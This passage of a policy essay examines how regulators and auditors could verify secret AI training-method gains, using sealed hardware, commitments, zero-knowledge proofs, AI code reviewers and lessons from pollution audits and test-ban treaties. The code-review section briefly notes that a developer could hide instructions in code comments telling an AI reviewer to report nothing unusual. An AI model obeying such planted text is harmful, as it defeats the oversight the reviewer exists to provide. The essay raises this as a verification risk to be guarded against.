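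The convention's record is only somewhat reassuring. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to industrial sites, apparently without any publicly known theft of a company's secrets. But as Scher notes, no state has ever used the right to a challenge inspection, so the strongest rules on managed access have never been tested in a real dispute. The United States also weakened those rules with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

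The known breaches of confidentiality at the OPCW took other forms. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had tried to hack the organization's wireless network from a car parked nearby. In 2019 internal documents about a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma became public. They concerned a dispute over the evidence, not trade secrets, and an inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had violated their duty of confidentiality. Still, the risk of foreign hacking and of leaks by dissatisfied staff is a good reason for an authority not to keep a library of training methods.

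### Sealed computing environments

A trusted execution environment could keep the method out of both parties' control during the measurement. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its contents so that even the computer's owner can't read them. It also signs a statement of which software it has loaded. The developer could put in the method and the inspector the test set, and the computer would release only the final loss.

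Parts of this already exist. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes suitable features in current processors and some AI chips. At the meeting, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed audits in which the developer never shares its model and the auditor never shares the test questions. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement for testing models, in which only software approved by both parties can run.

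An inspector can't approve a program without reading it, so the parties would have to split the software in two to keep a training method secret. Both parties could read the outer program, which would supply the training text, count operations and calculate the loss. The method would run inside it, hidden from the inspector.

The developer would rely on the chip's security. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that users must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer to manage the encryption keys, and that the chip offers limited protection against someone who can physically attack the machine. The inspector relies on the same protection to prove that the developer has not tampered with the result. Enclosures that reveal tampering would help both sides.

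Current versions are also unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. That would matter little for a measurement at 1e21 FLOP. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so at 20 tokens per parameter, that budget would train a model of roughly 3 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 6 gigabytes. At 1e24 FLOP, the model would have about 90 billion parameters, and training it would need more than a terabyte of memory for weights, gradients and optimizer state.

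### Code review that reports only a finding

An AI system could read the method on the inspector's behalf. Scher suggests having such a system screen code, experiment logs and research documents at high-risk organizations. It would tell human inspectors only what matters for compliance, such as the fact that a program contains a novel training algorithm, without showing them the program.

A short finding reveals little, but an inspector who could ask unlimited follow-up questions would soon learn a lot. The answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions before the review begins.

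Scher sees two difficulties with the reviews. Inspectors have to know that the right review takes place every time, and the reviewing system has to be competent, loyal and resistant to manipulation. A company could show the system a cleaned-up copy of the code, or hide instructions in the comments telling it to report nothing unusual.

The reviewer might recognize a new optimizer without being able to tell from the code whether it saves 5 or 30 percent of compute. But it could notice things that a sealed run conceals, such as calculations whose results the program discards, or a learning rate far below the one the same team uses elsewhere. Code review is therefore more useful for supplementing a measurement than for replacing one.

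### Commitments that the team opens if challenged

A team could also keep its records private while making any later change to them detectable. It runs its code and logs through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and gives the fingerprint to the authority. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. If the authority later challenges the declared gain, the team opens the files and the inspector checks that they match the fingerprint.

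The team can show that one log belongs to the original set without revealing the others. It fingerprints each log, then pairs up the fingerprints and fingerprints each pair, repeating until only one fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. For a set of a million logs, the team needs to reveal only the log being checked and about 20 fingerprints.

If a team fingerprints a file that contains only a short secret, such as a learning rate, an inspector can fingerprint every plausible value and see which one matches. The team can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it.

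Until someone makes a challenge, the authority learns only the time of the commitment. A challenge exposes the opened records, so the inspector might have to read them under managed access. The main limitation is that a fingerprint shows only that a record has not changed. The team can invent a log before fingerprinting it, or leave out its best run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that without an independent witness, a trainer could commit to consistent records of computations that never happened. Commitments are most useful when later evidence, such as an engineer's email, gives inspectors a reason to look for a particular run.

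### Proving a computation without showing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can convince others that it performed a stated computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The company rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate values. It then answers challenges at random points, and a company with a false result would almost certainly fail them. A common technique called sumcheck handles the large sums in a neural network by halving the problem each round, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

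Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons. AI chips are fast because they use imprecise decimal arithmetic, while the proofs need exact arithmetic with much longer numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, so the software has to handle the layers one at a time to fit the work on one chip.

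Proving that a particular trained model produced a given response now takes much less computation than it did until recently. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for producing such proofs. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and attaches a proof to each response, so users can detect whether someone has substituted a cheaper model or tampered with the text. Anthropic also suggests that these proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

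FlashProve generated proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve reaches its top speed by handling 24 requests together. A 1,000-token request handled alone takes about a minute at the single-request speed given by Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

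According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026), the proof covers only a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, a context of at most 1,024 tokens, and text generation in which the model always picks the likeliest token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic does not promise that its technical paper, its formally verified protocol and the software people run all match. Even a perfect version would prove only which weights produced a response, not how much compute the company had used to train them or whether better settings would have produced a stronger model.

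*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which comes closer to what a gain threshold needs. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. Because the auditor chooses the passages after the trainer has committed, the trainer can't adapt the model to the test. The auditor learns neither the weights nor the training data.

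However, the auditor has to know the model's architecture, so the system would keep a new optimizer secret but reveal a new kind of layer. The proof also uses a rounded copy of the weights, and rounding may affect one method's models more than another's, which matters when half a percent of loss can decide the result. Most importantly, Liang and colleagues designed the system to stop trainers from overstating a model's quality. Someone who wants to understate a gain can commit to a weak model and truthfully prove its poor loss.

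Proving the training itself takes far more computation, as the table shows. VeriLoRA, in the third row, proves steps of a light form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of parameters added to the model.

| What the proof covers | Model size | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response came from the committed weights | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the chip time of ordinary use | Pogorelec |
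| The committed model's loss on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds for the main operations | Liang and colleagues |
| One step of light fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times the plain step | Xia and colleagues |
| A whole pretraining run, checked by sampling | 405 billion | 2 to 10 percent added to training, by estimate, plus the proofs | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

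At the speed in the second row, one chip would take about a day to prove the loss on a million-token test set. Proving the full training run would be much less practical. If the ratio of 1,000 also applied to pretraining, proving a 2,050-dollar run of 1e21 FLOP would cost about 2 million dollars. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that training with a proof takes about 500,000 times the usual computation, which would raise the cost to about a billion dollars.

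The last row avoids most of this cost, but nobody has built the system yet. The trainer would commit to a private description of the training procedure, the data and the starting weights, then fingerprint intermediate results during the run. A device installed by the auditor would record the traffic between machines, providing the independent evidence that is otherwise missing. The auditor would pick steps at random, and the trainer would rerun them and prove that they matched the commitments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list thirteen unsolved problems. Their first design excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

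Some researchers would rather verify only inference for now and pause training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most effort into that approach, and notes that verifying training is harder but would let some training continue. A threshold on compute-equivalent gain requires verifying training.

### A blind measurement from start to finish

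Most of these tools can work together. Suppose the threshold is 1.2 at a baseline compute of 1e21 FLOP, and a team declares a gain of 1.15 for a method it wants to keep secret.

1. The inspector trains the baseline recipe in the open with 1e21 FLOP. It reaches a loss of 2.850 on a test set that only the inspector has. The same run can serve for every later declaration at this scale.
2. The team gives the inspector a fingerprint of its program and settings, and fixes the length of its run. A gain of 1.15 implies 1e21 ÷ 1.15, or 8.7e20 FLOP. The team must choose the length in advance so that it can plan its learning-rate schedule.
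3. Both parties examine a sealed machine with eight H100s and no network connection. The team loads its program, and the inspector loads the training text and the test set. An outer program that both have read confirms the fingerprint, starts the training and stops it at 8.7e20 FLOP, after about three days.
4. The outer program scores the finished model on the test set and erases everything else. The inspector receives the baseline's compute, the new method's compute and the new model's loss.

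If the loss is close to 2.850, the new method has matched the baseline with the declared amount of compute. If the true gain is 1.25 and the team has submitted its best settings, the run is equivalent to about 1.09e21 FLOP of baseline training, and by Qiu and colleagues' conversion the loss should be half a percent lower, at 2.836. The inspector can work backwards from that loss to a gain of about 1.25, and can detect an exaggerated gain in the same way.

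| What the team does | Declared gain | New method's compute (FLOP) | Loss | What the inspector concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain 1.15, good settings | 1.15 | 8.7e20 | 2.850 | The declaration is right |
| True gain 1.15, exaggerated | 1.25 | 8e20 | 2.864 | The declared gain is too high |
| True gain 1.25, good settings | 1.15 | 8.7e20 | 2.836 | The declared gain is too low |
| True gain 1.25, poor learning rate | 1.15 | 8.7e20 | 2.850 | The declaration is right |
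| True gain 1.25, with 7e19 FLOP of useless arithmetic | 1.15 | 8.7e20 | 2.850 | The declaration is right |
| True gain 1.25, but the team submits an older method | 1.15 | 8.7e20 | 2.850 | The declaration is right |

So the protocol catches teams that lie about a result, but not teams that deliberately produce a weak one. In the last three rows, the numbers are genuine but the conclusion is wrong. Secrecy makes this harder to detect, because in an open rerun a competent reader would probably notice the useless arithmetic or recognize the older method. The inspector also can't search for better settings, which is the only way to refute a low gain, because they are inside the sealed program.

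The authority could still do part of that search without seeing the method. It could require every sealed program to accept a multiplier for its learning rate, then run the program at half, the same and double the original rate. If doubling the rate lowers the loss, the inspector knows that the team tuned it badly, without seeing the rate itself. Each run would cost about 205 dollars at a tenth of full scale. However, the team writes the program and could make it respond to the multiplier in some other way.

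An AI reviewer inside the sealed machine could check for that. It could also look for useless arithmetic and even tune the method, as long as only the best loss it found left the machine. Scher and Thiergart see much promise in AI systems that both sides trust, because they could examine complex properties without revealing secrets, but they say this depends on the technology developing favorably. The developer would have to believe that the reviewer couldn't leak the method through its answers, and limiting those answers to a few digits would help. The inspector would have to believe that the developer's code couldn't mislead the reviewer.

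The authority could also wait until the team uses the method. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters to find novel methods. An automated reviewer could compare that code with the version fingerprinted earlier. If the team had submitted a poor learning rate and then trained a large model with a better one, the reviewer would detect the difference, and the inspector could demand a second blind run with the new settings. The team might say that it found those settings only after the measurement, which would often be true.

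## Auditors and national regulators

Someone outside the research team must carry out reruns, code reviews and blind measurements. Within one country, the developer could hire an auditor, as companies do for their accounts, or a regulator could measure the gain or appoint someone else to do it. Either may be reluctant to find a gain above the threshold, because the auditor could lose a client and the regulator might have to hold back a company that its own government wants to succeed.

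### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on hired auditors comes from Indian factories. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm they choose and pay. The auditor visits in three seasons, samples the air and wastewater, and sends the readings to the state's pollution board. On paper the rules are strict. Audit teams need relevant degrees, the board recertifies them every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board can decertify a firm that files inaccurate reports.

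The readings were still unreliable. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly 500 dollars) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and filling in the figures some other way.

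The researchers and the board randomly selected about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and tried a different system there for two years. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that the plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500.

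The colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings there as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings lay just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent, and auditors reported pollution levels 50 to 70 percent higher. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better firms.

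About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. The board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put those plants at the most risk.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't tell which one mattered most. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries, but they cite similar evidence from finance. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two credit-rating agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

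### A Gujarat-style audit of training methods

An auditor hired by a developer to measure a gain would have a similar reason to find 1.15 instead of 1.25. An unusually low price would be a warning sign here too. At 1e21 FLOP, tuning both methods at three scales costs about $100,000 in chip time, so a firm that charges $30,000 is probably not doing the work. An authority could also check whether declared gains cluster just below the threshold. If many lie between 1.15 and 1.2 and hardly any between 1.2 and 1.25, teams are probably adjusting their measurements or choosing which results to declare.

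Central payment would be fairly easy to copy, since developers could pay into a fund that the authority would use to hire the auditors. With thirty audits a year, repeating a fifth of them would raise the cost of chips from 3 million dollars to 3.6 million.

The bonus would need a different formula from the one in Gujarat, where auditors earned more when their readings agreed with the back-checks. Two firms that tune a method carelessly can agree on a gain that is too low. Since a successful run against a frozen baseline sets a lower bound on the gain, the authority could instead reward the firm that demonstrates the larger gain. A firm would risk being caught if it exaggerated, because the authority could repeat the winning run for about 2,000 dollars.

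Random assignment would be harder here than in Gujarat, where between 34 and 42 audit firms were working in the sample each year. Few firms can both train language models well and protect a valuable secret. If only three qualified, a developer would get its favorite a third of the time. The developer would also have to show its method to people who might audit a rival the following month. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes standard levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, lists credible oversight of auditors and rapid growth in their capacity among the conditions for such audits to work. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

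### The White House accord

Six American companies have promised to hire their own auditors. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should set up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team to check those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the process. The companies took on no new legal duties, though Trump called the accord morally binding.

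The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in early December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

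These auditors would check safety controls, and nobody has asked them to measure gains. But the companies are to hire them directly, as the factories in Gujarat hired theirs. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Auditors have made some of the sharpest criticisms of the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigor, and a firm might judge controls it had helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work. In Federal News Network's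 *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

Both commentators work for firms that could gain business from such rules, but the prices in Gujarat suggest that undercutting is a real danger. Qualifications and disclosure may not be enough, since Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and everyone knew who paid them. Independent review is closer to the back-checks that were part of the successful package.

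Defenders of the accord see value in companies taking responsibility themselves. Trump praised what he called "tremendous self-policing", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). His adviser David Sacks made a similar argument, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said safety is how trust is earned, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". The best practical argument for the accord is probably speed, since the companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, while Congress is still considering bills. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

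### Licensed auditors and an industry body

Several American proposals would let the government decide who may act as an auditor. The idea first gained ground in the states. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a campaign by Fathom, a nonprofit, for voluntary certification by independent panels, with some legal immunity for companies that meet the standards. Fathom backed a California bill of this kind, SB 813. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor began coordinating it in June 2026 with a second bill, AB 1405, to set standards for third-party assessments. The Virginia General Assembly was more cautious and, in *Chapter 426*, asked a commission to study independent verification organizations, as these auditors are often called, and whether the state could license them.

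IAPP's *A view from DC* recounts that Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires independent audits, and that a federal draft soon built on the idea. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published that draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4, 2026. It would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of CAISI, the government's center for AI standards, would license and oversee the auditors. The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the consultancy ML Strategies.

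The government can punish a lenient auditor by revoking its license. But Gujarat's board could already strike auditors off, and that power alone did not make them report honestly. The federal draft would also shield auditors from some liability. This could protect auditors whose unfavorable findings anger a client, but it might also protect careless ones.

A later House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators into their development process. OpenAI supports it, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). The bill is mainly about catastrophic risk, but an evaluator inside a company would also be well placed to notice when a team stops tuning a promising method too early. But working there for months could compromise the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues cite research by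 Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they become deeply involved in a client's interests.

The proposals also differ on what happens after a bad result. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three of them. Under the Great American AI Act, attorneys general could ask a court to stop a deployment. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter one, while OpenAI would give the government an advisory role. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior by themselves. She wants measurement standards and a duty to fix whatever the testers find. Her organization warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. In the group's *Proposals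 for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Bogen and two colleagues accept that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest but stress how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as his model. That authority is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. It is funded largely by fees and fines from its members and overseen by the federal securities regulator.

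If such a body measured gains, it could pool its members' fees, so no single developer could threaten to stop paying an auditor. Each member would want the body to catch rivals that understated their gains, but all members would benefit from a lenient procedure. Elon Musk's suggestion that companies test each other's models before release would work badly for measuring gains, because a company would have to give its method to the competitors best able to use it. The companies also offered the G7 governments a shared system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the results are enforceable.

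### What only a regulator can do

A hired auditor can ask for the log of a failed run, but the developer can refuse. A regulator with the right legal powers can demand the log, the code and the engineers' messages, and punish a company that withholds or falsifies them. It can also stop the company from using the method. These powers matter most when a team has left its best run out of a declaration.

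The law can also protect what the regulator learns. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without authorization can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. If an auditor did the work instead, the company would have to rely mainly on its contract with the auditor and on suing after a leak.

A national regulator would also see every developer's declarations. If three companies reported gains of about 1.3 for similar optimizers and a fourth reported 1.1, the regulator would know to check the fourth. An auditor who has promised one client confidentiality can't make that comparison.

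The regulator would not have to run every experiment itself. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* cites medicines, where companies conduct clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. Most such trials are meant to show that a drug works, so careless work tends to hurt the company. But some are meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and sloppy dosing or measurement can then help the company by making the two drugs look alike. Regulators therefore want evidence that the trial could have detected a real difference.

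A regulator of training methods could ask for similar evidence by having the team apply its tuning procedure to an older method whose gain the regulator had already measured. If the procedure found a gain of only 1.05 for a method known to have a gain of 1.4, the regulator would have good reason to reject the team's result for the new method too. This test would detect incompetent tuning, but it would be less effective against a dishonest team, which could tune the older method carefully and its own method badly.

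### Training compute under the EU AI Act

The European Union already requires AI developers to measure training compute and report to a regulator. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 ask providers to estimate the total compute before they begin a large pretraining run.

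Providers make the estimate themselves. They can multiply the number of chips by the running time and the chips' actual speed, or calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of training text. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 1e11 × 1.5e13 = 9e24 FLOP, just below the threshold. The guidelines accept an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent.

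That tolerance is reasonable for a threshold that mainly separates very large training runs from smaller ones, but it would make a gain threshold useless. If the true gain is 1.25 and each compute figure could be off by 30 percent in either direction, the reported gain could be anywhere from 0.67 to 2.3. The errors would cancel out if they affected both runs equally, so a regulator would need to require the same counting method for both.

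Training compute is also easier to check than a gain. A run of 1e25 FLOP occupies 10,000 H100s for about a month, which leaves traces in purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use. Outsiders can roughly estimate the compute from the published size of a model and its training data. But checking a gain requires knowing whether the team searched hard enough for good settings, which none of this evidence shows.

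The European Commission can question a provider's estimate, demand documents, and designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to enforce providers' duties. It can evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, request access to source code, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

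Fines of that size may be enough for the existing rule, because a provider that gives notice can still train and sell its model, though it takes on duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Companies would be more tempted to hide a valuable method. If a method is worth 10 percent of a company's annual turnover and the maximum fine is 3 percent, then by the earlier formula, understating the method's gain pays unless the chance of being caught is at least 10 ÷ 13, or about 77 percent. The power to remove a model from the market would make the penalty much larger if the Commission were willing to use it.

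The Act also gives the Commission a reason to measure gains one day. It allows the Commission to adjust the compute threshold in response to technological changes such as algorithmic improvements. To decide how far to lower the threshold, officials would need an estimate of how much less compute newer methods require.

### Export classification in the United States

American exporters also apply technical limits to their own products. Before shipping a product abroad, a company works out which category of the Commerce Department's control list it belongs to and whether the export needs a license. The company can ask the department for an official classification. It can classify many products with encryption itself and report once a year. For more sensitive ones, it must submit a classification request and usually wait 30 days before exporting widely.

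The government can later reject a company's reading of the rules, and the company sometimes has to pay a large penalty. In August 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei to foreign-made products that depended on certain American technology. The disk-drive maker Seagate decided that its drives were not covered and kept selling them to Huawei, while its two main competitors stopped. By September 2021 it had shipped more than 7.4 million drives, worth over 1.1 billion dollars. The department disagreed with Seagate's reading, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay 300 million dollars.

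The department estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's net profit from the sales. If a company keeps such a profit and pays twice as much when caught, breaking the rule is profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught is below 50 percent. Seagate's conduct was easy to notice because its competitors had stopped such sales. An understated gain in an unpublished method would rarely be as visible.

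A company can also comply with a numerical limit and still undermine its purpose. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 reached that speed, so the company offered Chinese customers the A800, which ran at 400. It later sold them the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Nvidia had classified its chips correctly, so the Commerce Department had to change the rule. A year later, it stopped using connection speed as a test.

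A gain threshold would encourage developers to split large gains into small ones. The regulator could change the threshold or the way it counts combined gains, but by then other laboratories might have learned the method.

The same department has also used export controls against an AI model. Its directive of June 12, 2026 forced Anthropic to pull Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026), though the company restored it on July 1. Five Democratic senators cited the case in a letter criticizing the government's "unpredictable approach" to overseeing advanced AI. The case shows how quickly a state can act against a developer under existing law. A company facing a gain threshold would at least want to know which measurement put it over the limit.

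### Staff and chips

A regulator needs people who can tell a badly tuned method from a weak one, and most of those people work for AI companies. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned to employ more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists and administrative staff, for a wide range of work on AI.

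The regulator's workload would also depend on the number of measurements. METR spent about 27 person-weeks assessing Anthropic. At that rate, thirty assessments a year would occupy about 18 full-time specialists. Measuring one method should take less time than assessing a whole company, but the regulator would also have to investigate suspicious declarations and handle appeals.

Chip time would be a serious expense only for the largest runs, and a regulator could charge developers for it, as Gujarat could have charged plants for the central pool. The regulator could gain expertise by borrowing staff from developers, but those staff might expect to return to their old employers.

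Companies largely choose how far to cooperate. The U.S. government signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Those tests give officials some technical experience, but testing what a finished model can do takes different skills from searching for the best settings for a secret training method.

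### When the state wants a low number

Even a well-staffed regulator might prefer not to find a large gain. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 says the country is in a race for global dominance in AI and sets out a plan to win it, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Under such a policy, an official who restricted an American company's best method would have to explain why Chinese companies should be allowed to catch up.

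The government also has a financial interest. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, another chip designed for the Chinese market, would need an export license. In August it agreed to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. A government that takes a share of the revenue from a product it regulates has a reason to let sales continue. Taxes, military contracts or a promise of new data centers could give it a similar interest in a profitable AI company.

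Officials could protect such interests without falsifying anything. They could adopt a well-tuned baseline that makes new methods look weak, set a small budget for searches, or accept an auditor's first result without a back-check. They could also audit few results and appear to be saving money. The government might still want to know the true gain for its own planning, and could pass an efficient method to its military while officially measuring the method's gain at 1.15.

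Secrecy would make such choices harder to challenge. In the summer of 2026 the White House was preparing a framework for testing advanced models before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and suggested changes, according to Fortune, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Companies can give useful technical advice, but if they help write an unpublished standard, outsiders can't tell whether they made it more accurate or merely easier to meet.

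A regulator can also be too harsh on a company that the government dislikes. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters, and the June directive applied to his company. That does not show that the directive was political, but if the criteria were secret, a company could never be sure. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants mandatory disclosures and access to the courts whenever the government tries to restrict a model. To review a restriction based on a gain threshold, a court would need the baseline recipe, the tuning budget and the measured losses, and it could hear the secret evidence in private.

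National regulators have been too lenient with a home company before, in the case of Volkswagen. Several European governments did not penalize the company even after American authorities exposed its software for cheating on emissions tests. In December 2016 the European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany, where Volkswagen is based, and against Britain, Spain and Luxembourg, which had also approved the group's cars for sale. The EU then changed its rules, and since September 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to 30,000 euros per vehicle.

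## Making the number credible to other states

If a regulator may go easy on companies at home, governments abroad will want evidence they can check for themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear tests. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests of nuclear weapons to a yield of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. To check compliance, each government needed to know the yield of the other's secret weapons, and the two took 16 years to agree on how to measure it.

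### Estimating the size of a distant explosion

At first each side relied on its own equipment outside the other's territory. An underground explosion sends out P waves, which pass through the earth much as sound passes through air. A seismologist measures the height and period of the wave in its first few seconds, takes the logarithm of their ratio and corrects for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude, M. American officials then worked out the yield, q, in kilotons from a formula that van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification*:

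M = A + B log q + bias correction

American scientists had derived the constants A and B from explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The bias correction accounts for differences in the rock under each test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the seismic waves, but the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so the same bomb produced a larger signal there.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, a constant error in magnitude multiplies every estimated yield by the same factor. The United States had known since 1965 that this factor could be almost 4. It had announced a yield of 80 kilotons for a test on an Alaskan island, but the Nevada formula gave 300. With an error of that size, a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 560.

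The estimates also had a random error, which officials described as a factor of 2. If a bomb's yield was exactly 150 kilotons, 95 percent of measurements would fall between 75 and 300, and more than half between 118 and 190. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this good enough, reasoning that repeated Soviet tests above the limit would show up and that a single undetected one would bring little military advantage. Seismologists could also have reduced the error by combining P waves with two other kinds of wave. If three independent methods each have an error factor of 2, their average has a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5.

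### Accusations based on half a correction

When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, American estimates put several Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a bias correction. But to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. Legal tests near the limit could therefore still appear to exceed it, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

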